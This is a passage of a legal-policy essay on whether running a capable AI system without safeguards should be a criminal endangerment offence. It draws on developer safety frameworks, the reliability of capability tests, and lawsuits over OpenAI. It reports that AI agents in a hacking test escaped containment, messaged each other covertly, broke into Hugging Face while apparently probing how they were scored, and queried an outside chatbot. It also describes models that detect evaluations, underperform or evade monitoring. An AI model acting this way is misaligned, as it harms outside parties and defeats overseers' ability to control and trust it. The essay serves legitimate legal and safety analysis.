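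Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The developer publishes the results honestly, follows an undemanding framework and releases the model without filters. A court applying New York's original ban could have found the risk unreasonable. Under SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, the developer may not have broken any rule, but a more careful competitor would break one by reporting an incident three days late.

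Requiring developers to describe their safeguards is still useful, because legislators can learn what is normal in the industry and write a more exact standard later. Until they do, a developer that discloses honestly can take risks that SB 1047 would have forbidden.

### A British offence for unsafe chatbots

RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill that the House of Lords approved on 18 March 2026. The amendments would make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, the offence would also cover pornography, bullying and encouragement of suicide, self-injury or eating disorders.

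Before making a chatbot available to the public in the UK, companies would have to assess the risks and deal with those they could identify. The prosecution would not have to show that anyone had acted on the content, so the offence resembles abstract endangerment.

How severe this would be depends on how the duty to assess risks relates to the ban on content. A popular chatbot answers millions of questions a day, and even a good one will sometimes produce something on the list. If one such answer were enough, almost every developer would be guilty. If the prosecution also had to prove that the company had ignored an identifiable risk, the offence would punish the failure to take a precaution, which is much easier to justify.

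RPC expected the government to oppose the amendments in the House of Commons. Ministers preferred to extend the Online Safety Act 2023, which regulates online services, to cover AI. RPC's account, published in June 2026, does not make clear what happened to the amendments. It refers to the Crime and Policing Act 2026, as if the Bill had become law, but still describes the chatbot offence as a proposal awaiting the Commons. The Act may therefore have passed without the offence.

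### Crimes, fines and civil penalties

A developer that breaks article 55 pays a fine, but a manager could go to prison if a British court convicted them of supplying an unsafe chatbot. The threat of prison matters most when the company can easily afford the fine, or when the people who made the decision will have left before the company is fined.

A regulatory fine can be harsher for a company than a criminal conviction. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €1.4 billion for breaking article 5 and up to €600 million for breaking article 55. Even the smaller sum is hundreds of times the highest company fine under article 437-bis or the highest penalty for one violation of SB 53.

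Criminal offences also need more exact wording and stricter proof of fault than regulatory rules enforced by fines. Article 101 of the AI Act requires intention or negligence before the Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model. For breaches of article 5, article 99 only lists intention and negligence among the factors an authority should consider. A phrase such as "reasonable and adequate" can work in a regulatory rule because an authority can issue guidance and warn a company before fining it, but it is a much weaker basis for sending an engineer to prison. A fine is also easier to justify than criminal punishment when the company endangered nobody, as Duff and Marshall suggest for harmless breaches of a fixed rule.

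Administrative authorities can also intervene sooner than criminal courts. The Commission can demand documents, test a model and request its recall without waiting for an accident. A criminal court normally punishes past conduct, and a prosecutor may have no power to stop a model that is still running.

The distinction between these penalties is not always clear. The European Union's 2026 regulation notes that national penalties for breaking article 5 may be criminal in nature, and therefore refers member states to *ne bis in idem*, the rule against punishing someone twice for the same offence. If a regulator has already fined the maker of an undressing app, a prosecutor who wants to charge the company over the same conduct has to take that rule into account.

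### Florida's investigation after a shooting

Where no endangerment offence clearly applies, prosecutors tend to wait for harm and then use ordinary homicide law. For example, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, a year after the shooting at Florida State University. Fortune (2026) reports that prosecutors had reviewed the gunman's conversations with ChatGPT to see whether the chatbot had aided or abetted the crime. OpenAI denied responsibility and said it had shared information with the police. In a press release reprinted in the Alachua Chronicle's *Attorney General James Uthmeier launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, Uthmeier said ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person.

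An AI system is not a person, so prosecutors have to find the necessary state of mind in the company or its staff. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide for lawyers, explains that aiding and abetting generally requires an act intended to help the crime succeed, not just knowledge that criminals may misuse a service.

The guide compares two earlier cases. Managers of the website Backpage had staff coach prostitution advertisers and rewrite their advertisements to disguise what they were selling. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. The delivery company FedEx allegedly kept carrying drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial.

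OpenAI looks more like FedEx, because it offers the same chatbot to everyone. A prosecutor could reply that a chatbot, unlike a courier, gives each user detailed, individual help. But no employee chose to give that help to the gunman, so the help is weak evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the shooting.

A charge based on recklessness would not require proof of such a purpose. Indiana prosecutors brought such a charge against Ford after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. They argued that executives had known about the design flaw and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

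In California, by contrast, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder and manslaughter after her two dogs killed a neighbour. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The state's supreme court later held that this kind of murder requires the defendant to be aware of endangering someone's life. The case suggests that if the law treated AI like a dangerous pet, a developer whose records showed 30 similar warnings would be in serious trouble. One that had never monitored its model could plead ignorance, unless prosecutors proved that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

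Florida prosecutors have demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm others, and its policies on reporting crimes. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* shows that they also demanded charts of the company's managers and lists of ChatGPT staff on three dates between March 2024 and the day of the shooting. In a homicide case, these documents can help show who knew what, but prosecutors must still connect that knowledge to the deaths. If it were an offence in Florida to omit required safeguards, the same documents might be enough to prove it, and prosecutors could have asked for them before the shooting.

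## Can "sufficiently capable" and "without safeguards" be defined precisely enough?

To convict someone of running a sufficiently capable AI system without safeguards, the prosecution would have to prove both the capability and the lack of safeguards. None of the criminal lawyers' proposals defines either. The leading developers have had to try to define both, because their safety policies depend on which models are dangerous enough to need special safeguards and which safeguards are good enough.

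### How developers set their thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a policy that describes levels of dangerous ability and what the company will do when a model reaches them. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google sets its "critical capability levels" by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, and then determining the minimum abilities the model would need.

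These levels are described in words rather than scores. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, a model reaches the second of three tiers for chemical and biological risk if it gives novices "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. A legislature could usefully copy the fixed year, because if the comparison were with today's tools, every careless release by another company would raise the bar for calling a model dangerous. But "meaningful" leaves open how much further a novice has to get with the model than with the 2021 tools.

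Such wording can easily turn out to be ambiguous. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. After publication, readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic (2026) clarified five weeks later that it meant the rate of improvement. This is a small correction to a company policy, but if the threshold had been in a criminal statute, a developer whose model had only made researchers more productive could have spent those five weeks not knowing whether it was committing a crime.

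The companies also differ on what a threshold triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. Google requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment, although it expects the weights to be secure during development. For models that can automate AI research, it also requires safeguards for high-risk internal use.

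Under the simpler rule in the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy or store a model if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds, or if the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company still promises to keep its existing filters, access limits and security for models above its chemical and biological thresholds. For a model that can automate AI research, it promises only to pursue the goals on its own safety roadmap.

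Anthropic also dropped its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, arguing that a pause would let less responsible rivals take the lead. Williams and Freund reply that, by this logic, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. A threshold is a weak red line if a company can abandon it when competitors ignore it. A statute would at least bind all of them.

### How reliable are the tests?

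Developers judge whether a model has reached a threshold largely by giving it tasks related to the danger. OpenAI calls its routine tests proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has, so the company also relies on expert attacks, outside evaluations and a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Google also says that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

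A high test score can overstate the danger, because answering questions about viruses is easier than making one. The danger can also be greater than a low score suggests, because the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, a problem called incomplete elicitation. Full elicitation can take better instructions, extra tools or many attempts, and a criminal who gets hold of the model may be more patient than the testers were.

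Developers know about this problem. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by the independent evaluator METR, lists the intention to test models at their full ability as a feature these policies share. That intention is harder to carry out. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model write out its reasoning or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. OpenAI now treats one-time test results as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use.

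Underestimating a model's capabilities can have serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity test got round the controls that cut them off from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. If an offence required intention, the same mistake would help the defence, because a company that honestly believes its model is below the capability threshold does not know it is running a sufficiently capable one.

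A further difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it realises it is being tested, whereas a driver's blood alcohol level is the same whether or not the police measure it. Even the lowest of OpenAI's three tiers for loss of control includes models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted, and may subtly underperform if instructed to. A model in the second tier can reliably avoid detection across a variety of test methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Google tracks stealth and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances) as a separate capability level. If these abilities grow along with a model's other capabilities, test scores will be least reliable for the models that an offence most needs to cover.

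It is already getting harder to show that a model is below a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

A developer's view of the same model can also change quickly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. If a charge covered the period between the two papers,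 the prosecution would have to prove what the company's managers believed while the evidence was still coming in.

### A danger line at 50 points

Suppose a legislature could reduce all this to a single score and set the danger line at 50 points. If the test has a standard error of 5 points, about two-thirds of results fall within 5 points of a system's true score, and about 95 per cent within 10.

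With a threshold of 50 and a standard error of 5, a criminal court convicts only above 60, because it adds two standard errors to protect the accused against measurement error. The 1.1 per mille blood-alcohol limit that German courts apply to drivers includes a similar safety margin. A regulator that has to protect the public subtracts two standard errors instead and acts from 40.

| True score | Chance that the court convicts | Chance that the regulator acts |
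|---|---|---|
| 40 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 45 | 0.1% | 84% |
| 50 | 2% | 98% |
| 55 | 16% | 99.9% |
| 60 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 65 | 84% | Over 99.9% |

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the court's chance of convicting is 1 − Φ((60 − *t*)/5), where *t* is the true score and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. A system with a true score of 55 is over the danger line, but the court will convict only if the test overstates the score by more than 5 points. That happens 16 per cent of the time, so the court misses about 84 per cent of such systems. The regulator misses almost none of them, but it also acts against 84 per cent of the systems with a true score of 45, which are under the line.

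Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. The average of four tests has a standard error of 2.5, so the court can convict above 55 and catches half of the systems with a true score of 55. With sixteen tests, the court can convict above 52.5 and catches 98 per cent of those systems.

But repetition does not correct an error that affects every test in the same way. If poor elicitation takes 10 points off each result, sixteen tests of a system with a true score of 55 will average around 45. The court will almost certainly acquit wrongly, and with more confidence than after a single test.

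The example also assumes that the court knows the size of the error. Courts know it for blood alcohol tests, but developers have no comparable figure for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", which left room for models to become more capable before they reached a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic conceded that its techniques could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

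Developers usually leave a safety margin that protects the public, as the regulator does in the example. OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. Google uses "alert thresholds" designed to warn it before a model reaches a critical level. A criminal court cannot reason like this, because convicting a company whenever nobody can rule out the danger would reverse the burden of proof.

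A legislature could avoid this problem by making it an offence to run a model above a certain size without first carrying out prescribed tests, or after those tests have failed to rule out a dangerous ability. The prosecution would then have to prove what the company tested and what it found, both of which are in the company's records.

This would also stop rewarding companies for not knowing whether a model has crossed a threshold. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one, because the consequences were so burdensome. The threat of prison would make that incentive much stronger if guilt depended on the company's own conclusion.

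### What does "without safeguards" mean?

Taken literally, "without safeguards" would cover very few systems, because a developer could escape liability by adding one weak filter. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face had no monitoring, but it did have controls meant to keep it off the internet, so the literal wording would not cover it. The offence therefore has to require adequate safeguards, and the law has to define "adequate".

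Adequacy depends partly on where the model is running. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company combines several safeguards so that one can limit the damage if another fails. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists four:

- training the model to behave as its developers intend, known as alignment
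- isolating the model and limiting the files, tools and networks it can reach
- blocking dangerous requests and actions
- monitoring the model and responding to unusual behaviour

OpenAI uses different safeguards at each of three stages, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

| Stage | How OpenAI uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Trains and tests it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
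| Internal use | Lets staff use it in their daily work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Deployment | Offers it to the public | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

OpenAI believes it cannot yet rely on alignment alone during research, so it trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Releasing a model at that stage would be dangerous, but the safeguards used while training it may still be adequate.

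The move from research to internal use may matter more than public release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model in internal use can have access to the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's infrastructure. A statute that required safeguards only from public release would not cover internal use, when the model first leaves isolation.

### A list, a reasonableness test or a safety case

A fixed list of measures is the easiest standard to enforce, and some precise entries could be drawn from OpenAI's current practice. OpenAI can stop the output of a research model within 35 seconds of an order, and it monitors everything its most advanced models do during research. Constantin reports that the monitoring introduced after the break-in checks every token (a word or part of a word), is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20 per cent to the computing required. A court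 could easily establish whether such a monitor was running.

The security of model weights already has something like the grades for gun safes, a scale of security levels published by the research organisation RAND. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary of Google's policy, explains that the company's new standard for misuse risks starts from level 2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. Level 4 would protect against theft by states. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic once promised to reach level 4 itself but now only recommends it for the whole industry.

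But a company can have every measure on a list and still be exposed. In July, OpenAI's models got round their isolation through an internal service for fetching software packages, which they also used to leave messages for each other. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. If a list had required only isolation and monitoring, OpenAI would have fully complied with it in the September case.

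A reasonableness test compares a developer's conduct with what a careful developer would have done with the same model at the same stage. It is more flexible because it can cover a weakness that no list mentions, but it also invites comparison with competitors. Google considers what safeguards other public models have, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already available. This is a sensible way to estimate how much one release changes the danger, but as a legal standard it would let every developer excuse its own weak safeguards by pointing to everyone else's.

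Reasonableness works best in extreme cases. If a model can break into well-protected systems, few experts would defend putting it on the open internet with no filters or monitoring. They would disagree much more about whether a filter that stops 97 per cent of attacks is good enough. A criminal court should acquit if reasonable experts are divided.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Other industries with serious safety risks already use them. For a model with dangerous biological knowledge, the developer might have to show that its filters withstand attack, that it would notice someone who kept trying to misuse the model, and that outsiders could not steal the weights. A gap in any of these steps would weaken the conclusion, however many measures the developer had in place.

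Google already uses a safety case to assess the remaining risk once a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI documents why it considers a risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions that may invalidate that justification. A written record of these conditions would be useful in court. For example, if a company wrote that its argument depended on continuous monitoring but kept the model running after the monitor failed, it would have difficulty claiming that it had no warning.

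The difficulty is deciding whether the argument is good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, describes full safety cases as something the company is working towards. The company doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models can change in unexpected ways at each new level of capability. No theory predicts what the next model will do as well as physics predicts how a new aircraft wing will perform.

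Developers also still make the final judgement themselves. OpenAI's internal safety group makes recommendations, its leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Some outside checks have begun. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic will effectively be "grading its own homework" for now, because independent review of its risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

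A criminal court would be a poor judge of a long technical argument on which experts disagree. It could more easily decide whether a developer had a safety case, concealed a failed test, or ignored its own conditions for stopping. An offence that covered only these failures would not punish a developer who was honest but mistaken, which is reasonable when the penalty is prison.

### Defining the crime in advance

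Article 103(2) of the German constitution allows punishment only if a law made the act criminal before the person committed it. The law must also be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids. This requirement of legal certainty also ensures that parliament decides what is a crime, rather than prosecutors and judges.

A statute can leave a numerical threshold to the courts, as the offence of driving while unfit does with the blood-alcohol limit. An AI company with its own lawyers and engineers can also reasonably be expected to study its duties more closely than an ordinary driver. But the courts had good evidence and a reliable blood test for setting the alcohol limit. If parliament made it a crime to run a "sufficiently capable" model and left the courts to define the term, the first defendants would not know what it meant until their trials.

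Technical change makes a precise definition hard to maintain. Anthropic published eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them within about three months. The latest version revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. In August 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI said that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building. A statute that copied either company's policy in 2024 would now contain definitions that the company itself considers outdated.

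The statute also cannot simply refer to a company's current policy, because the company could then change what counts as a crime by editing that policy. A company with a lax policy could legally do what would be a crime for a more careful competitor.

### Keeping the definition up to date

One answer is to delegate the details to standards, as with German gun safes. Parliament would define the basic wrong and the penalty, and authorise a public body to specify the tests, thresholds and safeguards. Each version of the standards would apply from a published date, and a court would judge a developer by the version in force when the developer acted. Parliament would still have to give the body real guidance, or the law would face the objection that Picotti raised to Italy's delegation.

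The industry might accept such a system. In September 2026, OpenAI called for the United States to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. It also supported Californian bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors.

Deciding what the public body should write is harder. OpenAI has proposed requiring all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of thresholds before going further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open both the exact threshold and how to pass the first check. One suggested measure, to be used alongside other tests, is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity gives an exact number, but predicting text well is not dangerous in itself. The EU's threshold of 10^25 computing operations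 has the same weakness. The measures that best describe the danger, such as meaningful help to a novice, are the hardest to apply consistently.

Licensing can use both kinds of measure. A crude but exact threshold, such as a set amount of computing power, would determine which developers need a licence. An expert authority would examine the tests and the safety case, and could require a new approval before the model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. A criminal court would only have to decide whether the company had a valid licence and kept to its conditions, as with a German nuclear facility. However, the authority would need enough experts of its own to make judgements that developers find difficult.

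An administrative limit below the criminal one, like the one for German drivers, would let a regulator act on dangerous systems that a cautious court would miss. In the example with the danger line at 50, the regulator could order more tests or stronger safeguards from a measured score of 40, while criminal liability would begin only above 60. The developer of a system with a true score of 55 would usually avoid prosecution but would almost always be subject to the regulator's action. Many developers of systems with a true score of 45 would receive unnecessary orders, but extra testing is a much smaller burden than a wrongful conviction.

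Disobeying the regulator's order could also be made a crime. A company that keeps running a model after an authority has told it to stop knows exactly what the law forbids, and the court does not need to measure the model again. But an order takes time. OpenAI's monitors caught the agent in September within minutes, whereas an authority might not hear of such an escape for days. An offence that applied only after an order would come too late in the worst cases, so the law would still need a ban that applies without an order to glaring failures, such as running a model without any monitoring after the developer's own tests have shown that it can break into well-protected systems.

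## Does operating a capable AI without safeguards fit endangerment better than the alternatives?

A legislature that can say which models are dangerous and which safeguards they need still has to decide when to intervene. It could ban possessing such a model, ban running or releasing one without the safeguards, or wait until people are in danger or have been harmed.

### Four offences for the same model

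Suppose a model can break into well-protected computer systems and guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The table sets out four offences a legislature could write to cover this case.

| Offence | What the prosecution must prove | Who is liable | What useful activity it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The model is above the capability threshold, and the accused controlled its weights | Anyone who holds the weights | All of it, including safety research |
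| Abstract endangerment | The model is above the threshold, and the accused ran, stored or released it without a required safeguard | Whoever made the decision or was responsible for the safeguard | Work that cannot bear the cost of safeguards, and perhaps open-weight release |
| Concrete endangerment | The same, and that particular people nearly came to harm as a result | The same people | Very little |
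| Harm-based offence | A death, an injury or a break-in, and the intention or negligence that caused it | Whoever was at fault, including a user | Very little |

The second table applies these offences to five cases and gives the time at which each would take effect.

| Case | Possession | Abstract endangerment | Concrete endangerment | Harm-based offence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure model that nobody runs | When the developer has the model | Never | Never | Never |
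| Internal agents with weak containment | As above | When the agents start work | When they nearly hurt someone | When they do damage |
| A public service without safeguards | As above | On launch | When a user nearly hurts someone | When a user hurts someone |
| An open-weight release | As above, and again with each download | On publication | Perhaps years later | Perhaps years later |
| A safeguarded service that still causes harm | As above | Never | Never | After the harm, if someone was at fault |

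### Inside the company

In the first case, a developer trains the model, discovers its capabilities in testing, then encrypts the weights and locks them away. Under a possession offence, the developer would be committing a crime as soon as it understood the test results. The law would have to allow time to delete the weights or apply for a licence, because otherwise developers would have a strong reason not to test. An endangerment offence would not apply, for the same reason it does not apply to dynamite in a locked and guarded store.

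A flat ban would mainly harm research. People who build filters and monitors need dangerous models to test them on, and a model that finds security flaws can help engineers repair them. The remaining risks are that someone steals the weights or that new managers decide to use the model carelessly. A licence and a storage rule would reduce both risks without requiring the model to be destroyed. This case does not fit any form of endangerment until someone leaves the weights poorly protected.

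In the second case, the company has 500 copies of the model work on its own software without monitoring, in a test environment with a known weakness. Abstract endangerment fits best. The offence would be complete when the responsible manager started the agents, and the prosecution could prove most of it from the company's settings and logs. To prove concrete endangerment, the prosecution would have to find someone the agents nearly hurt, which would be difficult because nobody was monitoring the agents.

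A near miss could still justify a higher penalty, as it does in the German offence of illegal racing. The company could avoid liability by paying for containment and monitoring, which in OpenAI's case takes about a fifth more computing. That costs much less than giving up the model.

### In the hands of the public

Under a harm-based rule, the provider of a publicly available service can escape scrutiny even after a serious near miss. Krook recounts the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the app Replika that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." Chail got into the palace grounds with a crossbow before he was arrested. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability. A court trying the attacker has little reason to ask whether the app should have had a filter for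 murder plans.

An aptitude offence suits a publicly available AI service without safeguards, because an authority can test the service from outside. The authority would request dangerous help under controlled conditions and record whether the service supplied it. The prosecution would not have to find a user who had obtained such help. Those who approved the launch would be liable. Filters block some useful work, since a virologist may ask the same question as a terrorist, but a provider can give verified researchers wider access.

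Open-weight release needs an abstract offence, because publication puts no particular person in immediate danger. A downloader can remove most safeguards, so a duty to release the model only with lasting safeguards would amount to a ban on releasing it. Outside researchers and small companies would then lose the chance to study and adapt the most capable models. But unlike a possession offence, this one would apply to the person who decided to publish the model, not to the thousands of people who downloaded it.

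In the last case, the developer has good filters, a user defeats them with a trick that no expert had foreseen, and somebody dies. Endangerment is the wrong charge against the developer because no required precaution was missing. The user is guilty of homicide, and Krook would also punish people who knowingly bypass a model's safeguards. The developer may owe compensation under civil law but deserves no punishment unless it was negligent. But if the developer learns about the trick and keeps the service running for months without fixing it, it is operating without the required safeguards.

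Companies and governments will often disagree about whether a harmful service had adequate safeguards. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT, accusing it of harming children and giving dangerous advice, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has built in protections for children. Florida's civil suit claims both negligence and strict liability, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Under strict liability, the state could win without proving that OpenAI was careless, which is more acceptable when only money is at stake.

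### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents in an internal test of how well its models could hack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents from this group took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

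OpenAI had deliberately switched off the models' safety filters to measure their full ability, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its test. The agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to a Hugging Face statement cited in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

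METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free AI model use. Their review did not cover earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation. The report is therefore strong evidence of what the agents under investigation did, but what OpenAI's managers knew beforehand would matter most in a criminal trial, and the evidence on that is weak.

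The four offences would have applied to this incident at different times, if at all.

A possession offence would have applied before the test began and might have prevented the attack by making the test impossible. But the agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, so a threshold that covered only the strongest model might not have been low enough.

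Abstract endangerment would have applied on 8 July, three days before the attack. Switching off the filters was not itself wrong, because a test with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the model. But it made containment and monitoring more important, and nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's managers might plead that they had underestimated the model. That is a poor excuse here, because a company that removes the filters to find out how well a model can hack must consider that the model may be very good at it.

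A charge of concrete endangerment would probably have failed, because nobody's life or health appears to have been in danger. Italy's new offence would not have covered a general research model in any case. A legislature could add the security of computer systems to the protected interests, but then the break-in itself would be the harm, and prosecutors would have little need to prove a near miss.

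A harm-based offence would have applied once the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, provided prosecutors could also prove the necessary state of mind. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done this intentionally, it would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. But nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack or even known about it at the time, so there was probably no one to convict of hacking.

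### California's two routes

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit legal group, took the harm-based route in September by bringing a civil suit against OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer-crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes such access. The suit also relies on a state law, in force since January, that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes the group's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

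The new law removes an excuse, but LASST still has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the access, even though OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own test until days later.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose a different theory, one very close to endangerment, in a civil suit filed on 16 November. In the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of having "endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta put the rule more simply in remarks quoted by Wells in the Wall Street Journal article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (2026): "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place."

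The suit rests partly on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. According to Boone, Bonta argues that OpenAI is a public nuisance because its conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The state wants a court to order changes to that conduct without having to show that infrastructure has already failed. A nuisance claim can thus address dangerous conduct before it causes harm, as an endangerment offence can, but a judge would have to decide afterwards which safeguards had been necessary.

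The other basis is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. A court could count differently, but the orders and the surrender of profits that the state also seeks would probably matter more to OpenAI.

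California argues that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Earlier losses of control would support this, much as Marjorie Knoller's earlier trouble with her dogs helped to convict her. But only incidents from before 8 July can show what OpenAI knew when it launched the test. OpenAI could also point out that one of METR's investigators published a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence titled *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The two positions are compatible if some kind of escape was foreseeable but the details were surprising.

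OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards. The first point may be true, but it supports a general rule more than it supports having no rule.

### Why endangerment fits

Abstract endangerment is the only one of the four offences that would have allowed the July test and still required OpenAI to run it differently. Developers need to know how well their models can hack, and a possession offence would prevent them from finding out. Under an endangerment offence, they could run the same test with the same filters off, as long as they isolated the agents properly and had a person ready to stop them.

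An endangerment offence also lets the court judge a human decision. Krook describes a problem that the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised in 2004. If manufacturers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, it is hard to hold them responsible for it, so society must either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap" in which nobody answers for the harm. An endangerment offence offers a way to avoid both. People at OpenAI chose to launch the agents and decided how closely to watch them, even though nobody there chose to attack Hugging Face. A court can judge those choices without tracing how an agent's reasoning led to the break-in.

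The remaining advantage of an endangerment rule is that it can apply earlier. In the personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, METR's investigator called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is speculation, but rules based on harm or near misses depend on it being wrong, because they rely on people surviving an event and learning from it. With a deadly virus or an AI system that nobody can shut down, the first clear proof of danger might come too late to act on.

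The advantage would be largely theoretical if nobody found out about the missing safeguards. According to KQED, California's law did not require OpenAI to report the July incident, partly because the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. As of July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures, but others may have had them too. An offence covering internal use would therefore need inspections and a duty to report failures even when nobody was hurt.

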